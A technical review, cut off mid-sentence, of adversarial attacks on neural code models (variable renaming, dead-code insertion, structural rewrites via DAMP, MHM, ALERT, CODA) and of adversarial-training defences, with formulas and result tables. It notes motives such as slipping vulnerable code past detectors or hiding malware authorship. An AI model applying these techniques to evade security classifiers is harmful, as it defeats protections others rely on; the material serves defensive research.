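# Adversarial training and feature squeezing as defences for neural code models

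## Neural code models and how they are attacked

A neural code model is a neural network that takes a program as input and returns a label, a name, a short summary or a search ranking. Developers use these models to flag vulnerable functions, find duplicated code and search large repositories. An edit that changes a program's text but not its behaviour, such as renaming a variable, can turn a model's correct output into a wrong one. The edited program is then called an adversarial example. The term comes from image recognition, where researchers found that barely visible changes to a picture could make a classifier misclassify it.

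Researchers have tried two main families of defence. Adversarial training searches for edited programs that the current model gets wrong and trains the model on them with their correct labels. Feature squeezing maps many different programs to one simpler input before the model reads it, for example by replacing every variable name with the same neutral symbol, which leaves an attacker fewer choices. Both address attacks on a trained model in use. *Security of Language Models for Code* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2024), a review of 68 papers, separates these attacks from backdoor attacks, in which someone plants a hidden trigger in the model during training.

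### What a code model receives, and the tasks

Many current models read a program as a sequence of tokens. CodeBERT, a model pre-trained on both code and English, splits uncommon names into pieces from a fixed vocabulary. *Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a variable called `index2dict`, which the model receives as `index`, `2` and `dict`. Renaming one variable can therefore change several input tokens everywhere the variable occurs.

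The older code2vec, built for Java, represents a method as a set of paths through its syntax tree. A parser produces the tree, whose leaves are mostly names and constants, and each path connects two leaves. Graph neural networks receive the program as nodes joined by edges and pass numerical messages along those edges. GraphCodeBERT reads both tokens and a graph of how data flows between variables.

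All of these formats preserve names, which are informative because of programmers' naming habits. *Generating Adversarial Examples for Holding Robustness of Source Code Processing Models* (Zhang, Li et al., 2020) describes a program about primes with a variable called `sushu`, the Pinyin for "prime number". A network learns the correlation between such a name and the program's purpose during training, even though the name doesn't affect what the program computes. When the variable was renamed `maxindex`, the classifier misclassified the program.

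In method naming, the model predicts a method's name from its body; code2vec chooses among about 200,000 names. In code search, a model turns an English query and each candidate program into vectors and ranks the programs by similarity to the query. Most of the other tasks are plain classification. Tian, Chen and Jin (2023) fine-tuned CodeBERT on five of them in *Code Difference Guided Adversarial Example Generation for Deep Code Models*. The last column of the table below gives the model's clean accuracy, which is its accuracy on unmodified programs.

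| Task | What the model decides | Data | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability prediction | Whether a C function is vulnerable | Two open-source C projects | 63.76% |
| Defect prediction | Whether a C or C++ program is defective, and how | CodeChef | 84.37% |
| Clone detection | Whether two Java methods do the same thing | BigCloneBench | 96.97% |
| Authorship attribution | Which of 66 people wrote a Python file | Google Code Jam | 90.35% |
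| Functionality classification | Which of 104 exercises a C program solves | Open Judge | 98.18% |

The reasons for attacking a model depend on its task. A developer might want a vulnerable function to pass a detector, or might want to hide who wrote a piece of malware. In code search, an attacker might want a library to rank high for a common query so that it gains users. The 64% score for vulnerability detection is poor for a yes-or-no question, even without an attack.

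### Edits that leave behaviour unchanged

Du, Wen and colleagues (2023), in *An Extensive Study on Adversarial Attack against Pre-trained Models of Code*, set three requirements for a valid adversarial example in classification. The model must classify the original code correctly and the edited version incorrectly, the edited version must follow the programming language's syntax, and both versions must give the same results on the same input. An edit that meets the last two requirements is a semantics-preserving transformation. The literature uses three groups of these transformations.

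Renaming changes the name of an identifier (a variable, parameter, field or function). The attacker must give every occurrence the same new name and avoid names already in use. Yang and colleagues rename only local variables and skip any whose name collides with a field, because a careless rename can change what the program does.

Dead-code insertion adds statements that never affect the result, such as a branch that never runs or the declaration of an unused variable. It leaves the existing code unchanged.

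Structural rewriting expresses the same computation in another form. Tian and colleagues use 20 rules of this kind, including swapping `for` and `while` loops, rearranging `if` chains, writing `i++` as `i = i + 1`, and moving a constant into a variable. Other researchers swap independent statements or reverse the two sides of a comparison. These rewrites need more care than renaming. For example, the rewriting tool must check that two statements are independent before swapping them. Some published lists also apply "unchanged behaviour" loosely. The list that Du and colleagues compiled includes adding a log statement, which changes the program's output.

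The standard attack on images has no direct equivalent for code. An image is a grid of numbers, so an attacker can change each pixel's brightness imperceptibly and still have a valid image. A variable name enters the network as an index into a vocabulary, where adjacent entries may be unrelated words and nothing lies between them. The derivative of the model's error with respect to this index is zero almost everywhere, so it gives no direction to move in. The attacker could add noise to the vector that the network looks up for the name, but they have to submit source text, and the altered vector would not correspond to any name they could write there. Random changes to the text mostly produce programs that do not compile.

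Anyone who reads a program can see that a name has changed, so researchers have had to find other ways to define a small edit. Some limit the number of edits, often to a single variable. Others require a variable's new name to look natural to a programmer.

### Renaming one variable in a sorting method

The best-known demonstration is in *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code* by Yefet, Alon and Yahav (2019). They gave code2vec a short Java method that sorts an array of integers by swapping neighbours, and the model predicted the name `sort` with a probability of 98.54%. They then tested two separate changes, neither of which affects how the method sorts. When they only renamed the parameter `array` to `ttypes`, the model predicted `contains` with a probability of 99.97%. When they instead kept the name `array` and added one unused declaration, `int upperhexdigits;`, at the end, the model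 predicted `escape` with a probability of 100%.

They had chosen `contains` and `escape` in advance, which makes these targeted attacks. An untargeted attack settles for any wrong output. Their method for finding the names, DAMP (Discrete Adversarial Manipulation of Programs), gets round the problem of the index by writing the variable's name as a one-hot vector: a list with one entry for each name in the vocabulary, holding 1 for the current name and 0 everywhere else. Unlike an index, this vector has a useful derivative. Ordinary training holds the program fixed and adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to reduce the loss $J$, the measure of error. DAMP holds the weights fixed and adjusts the name:

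$$v' = \bar{v} - \eta \, \nabla_{\bar{v}} J(\theta, c, y_{\text{bad}})$$

Here $\bar{v}$ is the one-hot vector, $c$ the program, $y_{\text{bad}}$ the wrong label the attacker wants, and $\eta$ the step size. The minus sign moves the vector towards a lower loss for the wrong label. An untargeted attack uses the correct label and a plus sign instead, which raises the loss for the correct label.

The result is no longer one-hot; it holds a score for each name, and DAMP takes the name with the highest score. Looking up a name's vector amounts to multiplying the network's table of name vectors by the one-hot vector. The gradient entry for any name is therefore the dot product of that name's vector with the gradient at the point where the vector enters the network. One backward pass thus estimates how substituting each name in the vocabulary would change the loss. The estimate can be wrong because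 it is linear, while a rename replaces one name entirely with another, so DAMP checks it by running the model on the renamed program. In the code2vec experiments, DAMP followed the two best names at each step, for at most two steps. To attack with dead code, it inserts an unused variable with a random name and then searches for a better name in the same way.

Yefet and colleagues measured robustness, the share of correctly predicted programs on which the attack fails. Undefended code2vec had a robustness of 6.0% against untargeted renaming of a single variable. When the attack instead added dead code, in the form of an unused variable declaration, robustness was about 22% (the paper gives both 21.83% and 22.83%). They suspect that the declaration has less effect because it changes the code in only one place, while a rename changes every occurrence of the variable.

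Replacing names with ones drawn at random from the vocabulary, with the same number of attempts, also broke about two predictions in three, leaving robustness at 34.10%. The gradient matters more when the attacker wants a particular wrong prediction. Robustness to these targeted attacks depended heavily on the target label, at 10.39% for `mergeFrom` and 82.80% for `clear`.

The 6.0% is not representative of code models in general. Yefet and colleagues also attacked two graph networks on a different task, in which the model fills a gap in a C# program with one of two to five candidate variables. Renaming an unrelated variable left GGNN with 57.99% robustness and GNN-FiLM with 83.55%. Code2vec has 200,000 candidates to choose from and fewer layers than these networks, but the experiment does not show which difference matters more.

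### Attacks that search by querying

An attacker who cannot compute gradients can still submit programs and watch the output. MHM (Metropolis-Hastings Modifier), the attack of Zhang and colleagues, edits only identifiers. At each step it picks one at random, picks a random replacement from a vocabulary, and asks the model for the probability $p$ of the correct label. It then keeps the rename with probability

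$$\min\left(1, \; \frac{1 - p_{\text{new}}}{1 - p_{\text{old}}}\right)$$

If $p$ falls from 0.90 to 0.80, the ratio is 2 and MHM keeps the change. If $p$ rises to 0.95, the ratio is one half and MHM keeps the change half the time. Accepting some changes that raise $p$ lets the search escape dead ends. Taking syntax trees as input did not in itself protect ASTNN. On programs the models had classified correctly, MHM succeeded in 92.1% of cases against ASTNN and 71.3% against a token-based network.

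MHM's random names can look absurd. In an example from Yang and colleagues, `buffer` becomes `qmp_async_cmd_handler`. Their own attack, ALERT, also renames variables, but it uses a pre-trained code model to generate names that fit the surrounding code and keeps the 30 closest in meaning to the original. ALERT needs the attacked model's confidence in the correct label. It ranks variables by how far that confidence drops when each is replaced with an "unknown" symbol. It then renames them in order, from most to least influential, choosing for each the substitute that lowers confidence most. If this greedy pass fails, a genetic algorithm combines partial renamings and keeps the more damaging ones. Against CodeBERT, ALERT succeeded on 53.62% of programs in vulnerability prediction, 27.79% in clone detection and 35.78% in authorship attribution. Programmers rated the naturalness of the new names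 close to 4 out of 5.

CODA, from Tian and colleagues, edits a program's structure as well as its names. It finds the class the model ranks second for the target program, takes a random sample of correctly classified training programs from that class, and keeps the 64 most similar to the target. It rewrites the target's loops, branches and arithmetic to match the style of those 64, then replaces its identifiers with theirs one by one, starting with the most similar names. In their example, the model relabels a sorting function as "palindrome" after its `for` loops become `while` loops and its parameters are renamed `t` and `len`. During renaming, CODA queries the model only to check whether the prediction has changed, so it needs far fewer queries than ALERT. However, it needs labelled programs from the training set, which an outsider may not have. Across the five tasks, it succeeded on 73.04%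 of programs against CodeBERT, compared with 38.48% for ALERT.

Du and colleagues ran five attacks under the same conditions on three models and three tasks. MHM had the highest average success rate, 57.83%, and used about 1,600 queries per program. ALERT reached 20.32% with about 1,900. Much of ALERT's deficit is probably due to its use of natural names, since random substitution was more successful throughout but also produced the least natural code. A simpler attack, which ranks variables by influence and then substitutes random names, reached 38.77% with 213 queries. Purely structural edits did worst, at 12.12% on average and under 1% in clone detection, where the training data already contain many pairs that differ in just those ways.

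Later work has tended to combine the two kinds of edit. The attack in *Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models* (2026) changes structure first and then searches greedily for new names. Larger models are also vulnerable. *Reassessing Code Authorship Attribution in the Era of Language Models* (2025) reports attack success rates of 17.83% against CodeBERT, which has 125 million parameters, 28.74% against DeepSeek-Coder, which is ten times larger, and 56.57% against Code Llama, though Code Llama was only partly fine-tuned for the task. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) finds that misleading names lead reasoning models to make more high-confidence errors.

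### What the attacker knows

DAMP is a white-box attack and needs the network's weights, or those of a similar network, to compute gradients. MHM and ALERT are query-based attacks and need only the network's outputs, but both use the probability of the correct label to guide their search. A service that returned only the predicted label would withhold that probability. Papers report query counts because operators can also limit the number of queries or treat a burst of near-identical programs as suspicious.

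In a transfer attack, the attacker prepares adversarial examples on a model they control and uses them against one they don't. Yefet and colleagues found no significant evidence that their examples transferred between graph networks. *Vulnerable Code Search* (2026), however, reports that in code search, programs edited with white-box access to a small model also worked against larger and closed-source models. The tasks and models differ too much for one result to refute the other, but keeping a model's weights secret looks like a weaker safeguard than it did in 2019.

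Once a defence is in place, the attacker's knowledge of it also matters. A static attack is prepared against the undefended model and then tried on the defended one. Yang and colleagues tested their retrained models this way, using adversarial examples saved from the earlier attack. An adaptive attack runs against the complete defended system, including any step that cleans the program before it reaches the model. Yefet and colleagues tested cleaning steps of this kind, but assumed that the attacker could see the model and not the defence. A good score under a static attack shows that the old examples no longer work, but not whether a new search would find others. How often a new search succeeds is a large part of the dispute over these defences.

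### Measuring an attack

The main measures are clean accuracy, robustness and attack success rate. Attack success rate is the share of attacked programs on which the attack makes the model err. If both are measured on the same correctly predicted programs, robustness is 100% minus the attack success rate. Papers differ in which programs they count. Tian and colleagues count every program that the model gets right before the attack, while Yang and colleagues also require the program to contain at least one local variable.

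Suppose a test set has 1,000 programs. The model classifies 640 correctly, 600 of those contain a variable to rename, and the attack flips the prediction on 300.

| Programs counted | Attack succeeds on | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, with a variable to rename | 300 of 600 | 50.0% |
| All correctly classified | 300 of 640 | 46.9% |
| Whole test set | 300 of 1,000 | 30.0% |

Comparing a defended model with an undefended one can mislead even when the same rule is applied to both. Suppose a defence lowers the number of correct programs from 640 to 540. Of those 540, 500 have a variable to rename, and the attack flips 200. By the rule in the first row, the attack's success rate has fallen from 50% to 40%. But the number of programs that stay correct under attack is still 340, and the model now gets 100 fewer programs right when the code is unmodified.

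An attack must also produce valid code to count as a success. Zhang and colleagues applied an attack designed for English text to their token-based classifier and misled it on 92.5% of programs. Only 11.1% of the misleading programs were valid code, so the true success rate was 10.3%. For summaries, there is no obvious line between right and wrong. Du and colleagues call an attack successful when the new summary scores zero on BLEU, a measure of word overlap with a reference text. A stricter or looser threshold would change all their summarisation figures.

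The data set can matter more than any of this. When ALERT attacked CodeBERT in vulnerability detection, it succeeded 53.62% of the time in tests by Yang and colleagues, who used functions from real C projects, and 4.23% of the time in tests by Du and colleagues, who used a Java test suite. CodeBERT was 63.76% accurate on the C functions and 98.70% accurate on the Java suite. A model whose accuracy is not far above chance probably gets many of its answers right by a thin margin, so a small change to the input is enough to make them wrong.

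## Training against worst-case program edits

DAMP, MHM and ALERT search for a harmful edit after training. Adversarial training runs a similar search during training, against the model's current weights. In *Semantic Robustness of Models of Source Code*, Ramakrishnan, Henkel and colleagues (2020) expressed this as a single optimisation problem for programs, adapting a formulation that Madry and colleagues used for images.

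### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for the weights $\theta$ that give the lowest average loss $J$ over pairs of a program $c$ and its correct label $y$:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(c,y)\sim D} \; J(\theta, c, y)$$

$D$ is the distribution that the programs and labels come from, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it. In practice this means an average over the training set. Adversarial training replaces the loss on the program itself with the highest loss that any permitted edit can cause:

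$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(c,y)\sim D} \left[ \max_{q \in Q^k} J(\theta, q(c), y) \right]$$

Here $q$ is a sequence of $k$ edits, and applying them to $c$ gives the program $q(c)$. Each edit combines a transformation $t$, such as "rename a variable", with a choice $r$, such as the new name. For two edits, $q(c) = t_2(r_2, t_1(r_1, c))$. The set $Q^k$ contains every such sequence. Ramakrishnan and colleagues use the term k-adversary for an attacker who always finds the worst sequence in $Q^k$, so a 5-adversary makes five edits.

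The maximization step searches for the worst edits with the weights fixed. The minimization step then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the edited program. The search must then be repeated, because different edits may be the worst for the new weights. Data augmentation adds edited programs without checking which ones hurt the model.

Solving the inner problem exactly could guarantee that no k-adversary can change the prediction for a given program. A classifier's usual loss is $J = -\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability it assigns to the correct label. If the maximum loss for the program is below $\ln 2$ (about 0.69), then $p$ stays above one half under every permitted sequence of edits, so the correct label remains the most probable.

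### Why the inner search is hard

Program edits are discrete choices, and the number of combinations grows quickly. A transformation that renames all $n$ arguments of a function has roughly $|V|^n$ outcomes, where $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. Ramakrishnan and colleagues used an input vocabulary of 15,000 tokens, which gives 225 million ways to rename two arguments. Applying transformations in sequence multiplies the choices further. Eight transformations can form $8^5 = 32{,}768$ sequences of length five, not counting the choice of names.

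They also proved that the general problem is PSPACE-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. The corresponding problem for images is NP-complete, which most computer scientists believe is easier.

The proof uses finite automata, machines that read a word letter by letter and end in an accepting or a rejecting state. Deciding whether there is a word that several automata all accept is PSPACE-complete. The proof constructs a program with one variable for each automaton, holding that automaton's current state. A single transformation takes a letter and updates every variable to its automaton's next state. The loss is 1 if all the variables hold accepting states and 0 otherwise. An edit sequence with a loss of 1 therefore spells out a word that every automaton accepts, so anyone who could always find the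 worst sequence could also solve the automata problem.

The theorem allows arbitrary transformations and very long sequences. The transformation in the proof changes the values the program assigns, so it would not count as semantics-preserving. The proof therefore does not show that finding the worst new name for one variable is this hard. For short sequences of ordinary edits, the main obstacle is the number of combinations.

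### Building and filling a program sketch

Ramakrishnan and colleagues split the search into two parts. They go through the transformation sequences one at a time, using each to produce a program sketch, which is a transformed program with holes for names or strings. They then use a gradient to choose what fills the holes.

Sketches also solve a problem of speed. A transformation works on a program's syntax tree and requires a program-analysis tool, while the model receives tokens or tree paths. Running the tool and converting its output at every training step would take far too long. Ramakrishnan and colleagues therefore build all the sketches before training starts, and training itself only has to fill the holes. If $S_c$ is the set of sketches made from program $c$, and $z[r]$ is sketch $z$ with its holes filled by $r$, the objective becomes

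$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(c,y)\sim D} \left[ \max_{z \in S_c,\; r \in R} J(\theta, z[r], y) \right]$$

where $R$ is the set of possible fillings.

Henkel (2022), in *Learning from Code and Non-Code Artifacts*, a doctoral dissertation with a chapter on this work, gives a short Java method as an example:

```java
public void incrementWeight(double weight) {
    this.weight += weight;
}
```

Renaming the parameter and inserting a print statement gives a sketch with two holes. Hole A occurs twice because the parameter does:

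```java
public void incrementWeight(double HOLE_A) {
    this.weight += HOLE_A;
    System.out.println("HOLE_B");
}
```

The algorithm puts a placeholder token in each hole, runs the model, and uses the gradient to score every candidate name, as DAMP does. When a hole occurs more than once, it averages the scores. It also fills each hole differently, so that two variables cannot end up with the same name.

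Suppose that the vocabulary contained only three candidates, with these invented scores:

| Candidate | A, in the signature | A, in the assignment | A, average | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `index` | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| `reset` | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| `size` | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

The best filling for hole A is `reset`. It is also the best for hole B, but if A takes it, B has to take its next best, `index`:

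```java
public void incrementWeight(double reset) {
    this.weight += reset;
    System.out.println("index");
}
```

The method still adds the same amount to the same field but now also prints a word. The algorithm measures the loss on this program, does the same for every other sketch, and keeps the program with the highest loss. If no edit raises the loss, it keeps the original.

This sketch needs two edits, but Ramakrishnan and colleagues trained with only one edit per program ($k = 1$), so there are only as many sketches as transformations. Five of their eight transformations can change `incrementWeight`. The other three require a local variable, a loop or a Boolean constant, and the function contains none of these.

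### Shortcuts during training

Even with one edit per program, solving the inner problem at every step was too slow, so the training procedure only approximates the objective. It refills the holes once per epoch (one pass through the training data) for one model and once every two epochs for the other. By the end of that interval, a name that hurt the model at the start may have become harmless.

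The procedure also chooses the worst transformation for a whole batch of programs, whereas the objective uses the worst one for each program. For example, in a batch of two programs, wrapping each in a `try` block might give losses of 2.0 and 0.5, while inserting a print statement might give 0.4 and 1.8. Using the worst edit for each program, as the objective requires, gives an average loss of 1.9. The procedure instead compares the average losses of the two transformations, 1.25 and 1.1, and trains on the `try` block for both programs, so the second program contributes a loss of 0.5 instead of 1.8.

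The gradient search is also simpler than DAMP's. It takes one step and accepts the top-scoring name, without DAMP's second step or second candidate. The renaming transformations, rather than the search, determine which variable to rename. They pick one at random when the sketches are built, so training apparently tries new names for the same variable each time. Henkel notes that a later attack by Srikant and colleagues optimises the location as well as the name.

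The training loss is a weighted sum, with 0.4 on the loss for the original program and 0.6 on the adversarial loss. Ramakrishnan and colleagues included the original programs because adversarial training tends to lower accuracy on unmodified programs, and they chose the weights by trying several values.

### The eight transformations

The experiments measure performance on method naming by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, calculated over the words in the method name. If the correct name is `indexOfTarget` and the model predicts `indexOf`, precision is 1, recall is two thirds and F1 is 0.8. The tables below give F1 on a scale from 0 to 100.

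Ramakrishnan and colleagues tested two models. The first, seq2seq, is a general-purpose recurrent network that reads a program as a sequence of word pieces. The second, code2seq, a successor to code2vec, reads a random sample of paths through the syntax tree and produces the name word by word. The researchers used two Java datasets (java-small and CodeSearchNet Java) and two Python datasets (CodeSearchNet Python and Py150), and cut each to 150,000 training programs and 20,000 test programs to keep the computation manageable.

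They first tested normally trained models on each transformation separately. The table shows how many F1 points the models lost on java-small, where clean F1 was 37.8 for seq2seq and 41.4 for code2seq. In each cell, the first number is for random fillings and the second is for fillings chosen by gradient.

| Transformation | Loss for seq2seq | Loss for code2seq |
|---|---|---|
| Add a branch that never runs, declaring a variable | 4.0 / 7.7 | 1.4 / 2.9 |
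| Insert a print statement | 2.7 / 6.1 | 3.8 / 10.2 |
| Wrap the method in `try` and `catch` | 2.5 / 9.4 | 1.4 / 7.8 |
| Rename a field | 2.3 / 5.4 | 2.0 / 2.0 |
| Rename a parameter | 0.3 / 3.0 | 0.3 / 4.7 |
| Rename a local variable | 0.3 / 2.2 | 0.0 / 2.5 |
| Replace `true` or `false` with an equivalent comparison | 0.0 / 0.7 | 0.2 / 0.5 |
| Unroll a `while` loop by one step | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.4 / 0.4 |

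Inserted code did the most damage, because it adds new words to the program. Randomly renaming a parameter or local variable did almost nothing, but using the gradient to guide the renaming made it noticeably more harmful. In the experiments by Yefet and colleagues, renaming hurt code2vec more than an unused declaration did. The two studies used different models and measures, so their rankings don't contradict each other, but they suggest that a defence against renaming alone would leave a large gap.

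Inserting a print statement, the edit that hurt code2seq most, isn't strictly semantics-preserving because it changes the program's output. Renaming a field within a method preserves semantics only if the rest of the class uses the new name too.

### Results against a single edit

Ramakrishnan and colleagues compared their method with three alternatives. Normal training uses only the original programs. Data augmentation adds one randomly edited copy of each program, fixed throughout training. Random adversarial training selects the transformation with the highest loss but fills the holes at random. Each cell in the table below shows clean F1 followed by F1 under attack. The attacker tries all eight transformations on every test program, uses the tested model's gradients to fill the holes, and keeps the worst result.

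| Model and dataset | Normal | Augmentation | Random adversarial | Gradient adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seq2seq, java-small | 37.8 / 23.3 | 38.8 / 27.8 | 40.0 / 27.5 | 40.7 / 32.0 |
| seq2seq, CodeSearchNet Java | 32.3 / 17.2 | 32.6 / 21.4 | 38.1 / 30.1 | 37.8 / 32.8 |
| seq2seq, CodeSearchNet Python | 28.9 / 16.2 | 29.8 / 20.9 | 36.6 / 29.8 | 36.2 / 32.2 |
| seq2seq, Py150 | 34.3 / 22.0 | 33.7 / 24.0 | 41.8 / 33.4 | 41.8 / 37.1 |
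| code2seq, java-small | 41.4 / 24.6 | 42.3 / 23.4 | 42.3 / 28.1 | 43.6 / 31.6 |
| code2seq, CodeSearchNet Java | 39.2 / 19.6 | 39.4 / 19.7 | 40.0 / 23.5 | 40.6 / 27.5 |
| code2seq, CodeSearchNet Python | 37.4 / 21.0 | 36.8 / 20.8 | 37.6 / 22.5 | 37.3 / 23.8 |
| code2seq, Py150 | 39.7 / 23.7 | 39.7 / 24.4 | 40.0 / 26.6 | 40.2 / 29.5 |

Gradient adversarial training gave the highest F1 under attack for both models on every dataset. On CodeSearchNet Python, it raised seq2seq's F1 under attack from 16.2 to 32.2, while code2seq gained only 2.8 points. The average gain across the four datasets was about 14 points for seq2seq and 6 for code2seq.

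On CodeSearchNet Python, adversarial training raised seq2seq's clean F1 from 28.9 to 36.2 and reduced the loss to the attack from 12.7 points to 4.0. Better predictions on unmodified code therefore account for 7.3 points of the 16-point gain in F1 under attack, and the smaller loss accounts for the other 8.7.

Random filling improved predictions on unmodified code as much as the gradient search did, reaching a clean F1 of 36.6, so the gradient search does not explain the improvement. Augmentation reached only 29.8. Variety may be one reason, since augmentation provides a single fixed copy of each program, while adversarial training can draw on up to eight sketches. Seq2seq may also have had unusual room to improve after normal training, as it started 8.5 points behind code2seq on this dataset and nearly caught up. The experiment does not separate these explanations.

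Random filling also accounts for much of the improvement under attack. On CodeSearchNet Python it raised seq2seq from 16.2 to 29.8, 85% of what the gradient version achieved. Someone training a similar model could therefore get most of the benefit without computing gradients for the holes. The gradient mattered more for code2seq, where random filling gave only about half the gain on each dataset.

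*Semantic Robustness of Models of Source Code* (Henkel, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2022), the conference version of the work, states that robust training beat augmentation in every evaluation. The 2020 results contain exceptions, all for seq2seq on java-small. Augmentation beat random adversarial training against a single gradient-chosen edit (27.8 to 27.5) and gradient adversarial training against five edits with random fillings (31.7 to 31.3). These margins are tiny, but augmentation takes much less computation, and on that dataset it was competitive with random adversarial training throughout.

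### Results against five edits

Training with a 1-adversary is only practical if the resulting model also withstands longer sequences of edits. Ramakrishnan and colleagues tested this with a 5-adversary that uses gradients to fill the holes. The table gives F1 scores under this attack.

| Model and dataset | Normal | Augmentation | Random adversarial | Gradient adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
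| seq2seq, java-small | 11.5 | 23.5 | 21.7 | 26.3 |
| seq2seq, CodeSearchNet Java | 9.8 | 15.6 | 25.1 | 29.7 |
| seq2seq, CodeSearchNet Python | 10.4 | 14.4 | 25.3 | 29.4 |
| seq2seq, Py150 | 16.5 | 19.1 | 28.1 | 33.4 |
| code2seq, java-small | 15.5 | 14.5 | 22.4 | 27.3 |
| code2seq, CodeSearchNet Java | 12.1 | 11.8 | 17.6 | 22.0 |
| code2seq, CodeSearchNet Python | 15.6 | 15.8 | 17.6 | 20.6 |
| code2seq, Py150 | 18.2 | 17.8 | 22.1 | 25.1 |

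On CodeSearchNet Java, the normally trained seq2seq model's score fell from 32.3 to 9.8, while the adversarially trained model's score fell from 37.8 to 29.7. Across all four datasets, adversarial training reduced seq2seq's average drop by 56%, from 21.3 points to 9.4, which Henkel describes as 56% more robust. For code2seq, it reduced the drop by 31%, from 24.1 points to 16.7.

Protection therefore carries over from one edit to five, but all five come from the eight transformations used in training. The experiment did not test other transformations, such as CODA's swaps between `for` and `while` loops.

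The 5-adversary is also much weaker than its definition. Of the 32,768 possible sequences, the attack tried ten chosen at random for each program. When Ramakrishnan and colleagues tried more on CodeSearchNet Java, the F1 of the adversarially trained seq2seq kept falling:

| Sequences tried | F1 under attack |
|---|---|
| 10 | 29.7 |
| 20 | 28.5 |
| 30 | 27.9 |
| 40 | 27.6 |
| 50 | 27.4 |

They conclude that the attack saturates quickly, and the curve does flatten. But 50 sequences are 0.15% of the total, and a small random sample can easily miss a rare sequence that does great damage. They stopped there because of the time required. For code2seq, preparing and evaluating ten sequences for each of 20,000 programs took about three hours, so trying every sequence at that rate would take more than a year for one dataset.

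Any incomplete search has the same limitation. If $\hat{q}$ is the sequence that the search finds, then

$$J(\theta, \hat{q}(c), y) \;\le\; \max_{q \in Q^k} J(\theta, q(c), y)$$

The experiments measure the left side, which can be low either because the model is robust or because the search was poor. This result therefore lacks the guarantee that an exact maximum would provide. The attacks run against the trained models themselves, so they are better evidence than a static attack, but a stronger search could still find damaging edits that this one missed during both training and testing.

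### Why code2seq gained less

Ramakrishnan and colleagues conjecture that code2seq is harder to protect because it works from sampled paths through the syntax tree. One edit can change several paths. If a variable occurs five times, renaming it alters every path that begins or ends at any of those five leaves, but changes the words in only five places in seq2seq's input.

Their experiments do not test this conjecture directly, and the results for single transformations support it only in part. Gradient-chosen renaming of parameters and local variables hurt code2seq more than seq2seq, as did the print statement, but code2seq lost less to dead code, the `try` block and field renaming. Some of the contrast between the models also comes from seq2seq's gain on unmodified programs, which code2seq mostly lacked. On CodeSearchNet Python, the damage from the attack fell by 8.7 points for seq2seq and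 2.9 for code2seq. That gap is still large, but smaller than the 16.0 against 2.8 that includes changes on unmodified programs. Ramakrishnan and colleagues suggest that pruning the syntax tree, which other researchers had combined with adversarial training, could be added to their framework.

Henkel calls code2seq naturally more robust than seq2seq, but this depends on the measure. Without any defence, code2seq had a higher F1 under a single-edit attack on all four datasets. However, it also had a higher F1 before the attack and lost more points on each dataset, such as 19.6 on CodeSearchNet Java compared with 15.1 for seq2seq. An operator who cares about output quality under attack would prefer code2seq, but its use of program structure did not make it less sensitive to edits.

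### Code from other sources and languages

Henkel's dissertation gives the same F1 scores against a single gradient-chosen edit as the 2020 paper. It also tests the models on unmodified code from sources they had not trained on. Henkel, both alone and with colleagues, reports that adversarial training helped when the new code was in the same language. In the dissertation's figures, F1 rose in seven of eight comparisons. The largest gain was for seq2seq trained on Py150 and tested on CodeSearchNet Python, from 19.97 to 31.93. The exception was code2seq trained on CodeSearchNet Python and tested on Py150, which fell from 23.31 to 23.20.

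These tests compare normal training with gradient adversarial training but don't include random filling. Random filling matched the gradient version on clean code from the same source, so it might well do so here too, and the benefit may come from training on varied programs.

Adversarial training did not consistently improve F1 when seq2seq was trained on Java and tested on Python. It raised F1 from 19.36 to 22.21 when the model was trained on java-small and tested on naming Python methods from CodeSearchNet, but lowered it from 22.15 to 16.38 on the same methods when the training data was CodeSearchNet Java.

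## How clean and adversarial examples are combined in training

Ramakrishnan and colleagues trained on a weighted sum of the losses on the original program and the edited program, and searched for new edits every epoch or two. Some other researchers leave the original program out of the loss, and some generate one set of adversarial examples and never update it. *A comparative study of adversarial training methods for neural models* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2023) sorts the published methods into five recipes and compares them. It uses "adversarial training" broadly, to include recipes that never run a new search against the model during training.

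### The five recipes

One example is the program about primes that MHM attacked. The classifier labelled it correctly when a variable was named `sushu` and incorrectly when that variable was named `maxindex`. The model's losses below are invented, and a third name is added for comparison.

| Variable name | Loss | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| `sushu` (original) | 0.1 | Correct |
| `total` | 1.0 | Correct |
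| `maxindex` | 2.0 | Wrong |

The `maxindex` version is an adversarial example. The `total` version is only a perturbed program, because the edit raised the loss but the prediction is still correct. All three versions keep the same correct label $y$ in training. The formulas below give each recipe in its standard form, where $c$ is the original program and $c'$ is the adversarial example.

Direct mixing begins with an attack on a normally trained model. The attack yields a set $A$ of adversarial examples, which the researchers add to the original training set $D$. They then train a new model on everything with the ordinary loss:

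$$\min_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{|D|+|A|} \left[ \sum_{(c,y)\in D} J(\theta, c, y) + \sum_{(c',y)\in A} J(\theta, c', y) \right]$$

Each adversarial example counts as much as any other program, so the influence of the whole set depends on its size.

Composite loss gives the two kinds of program separate terms:

$$\alpha \, J(\theta, c, y) + (1-\alpha) \, J(\theta, c', y)$$

The weight $\alpha$ determines how much the adversarial examples count in training, regardless of their number. The formula works equally well with stored or newly generated adversarial examples. In the original version for images, training generates the adversarial example $c'$ from the model's current weights at every step.

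Adversarial fine-tuning starts with a normally trained model, generates adversarial examples by attacking it, and trains it on those examples for a few more epochs, sometimes with original programs mixed in. The examples target the model's weights at the start of fine-tuning, and a short run leaves little time for them to become outdated as the weights change.

Min-max training, the objective from the previous section, uses only the version of a program with the highest loss. The original program has no separate loss term, so it is used only if no edit raises the loss. The selected version does not have to fool the model, because min-max training picks the version with the highest loss even if the model classifies all three correctly.

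The last recipe adds a term for the original program to the min-max objective:

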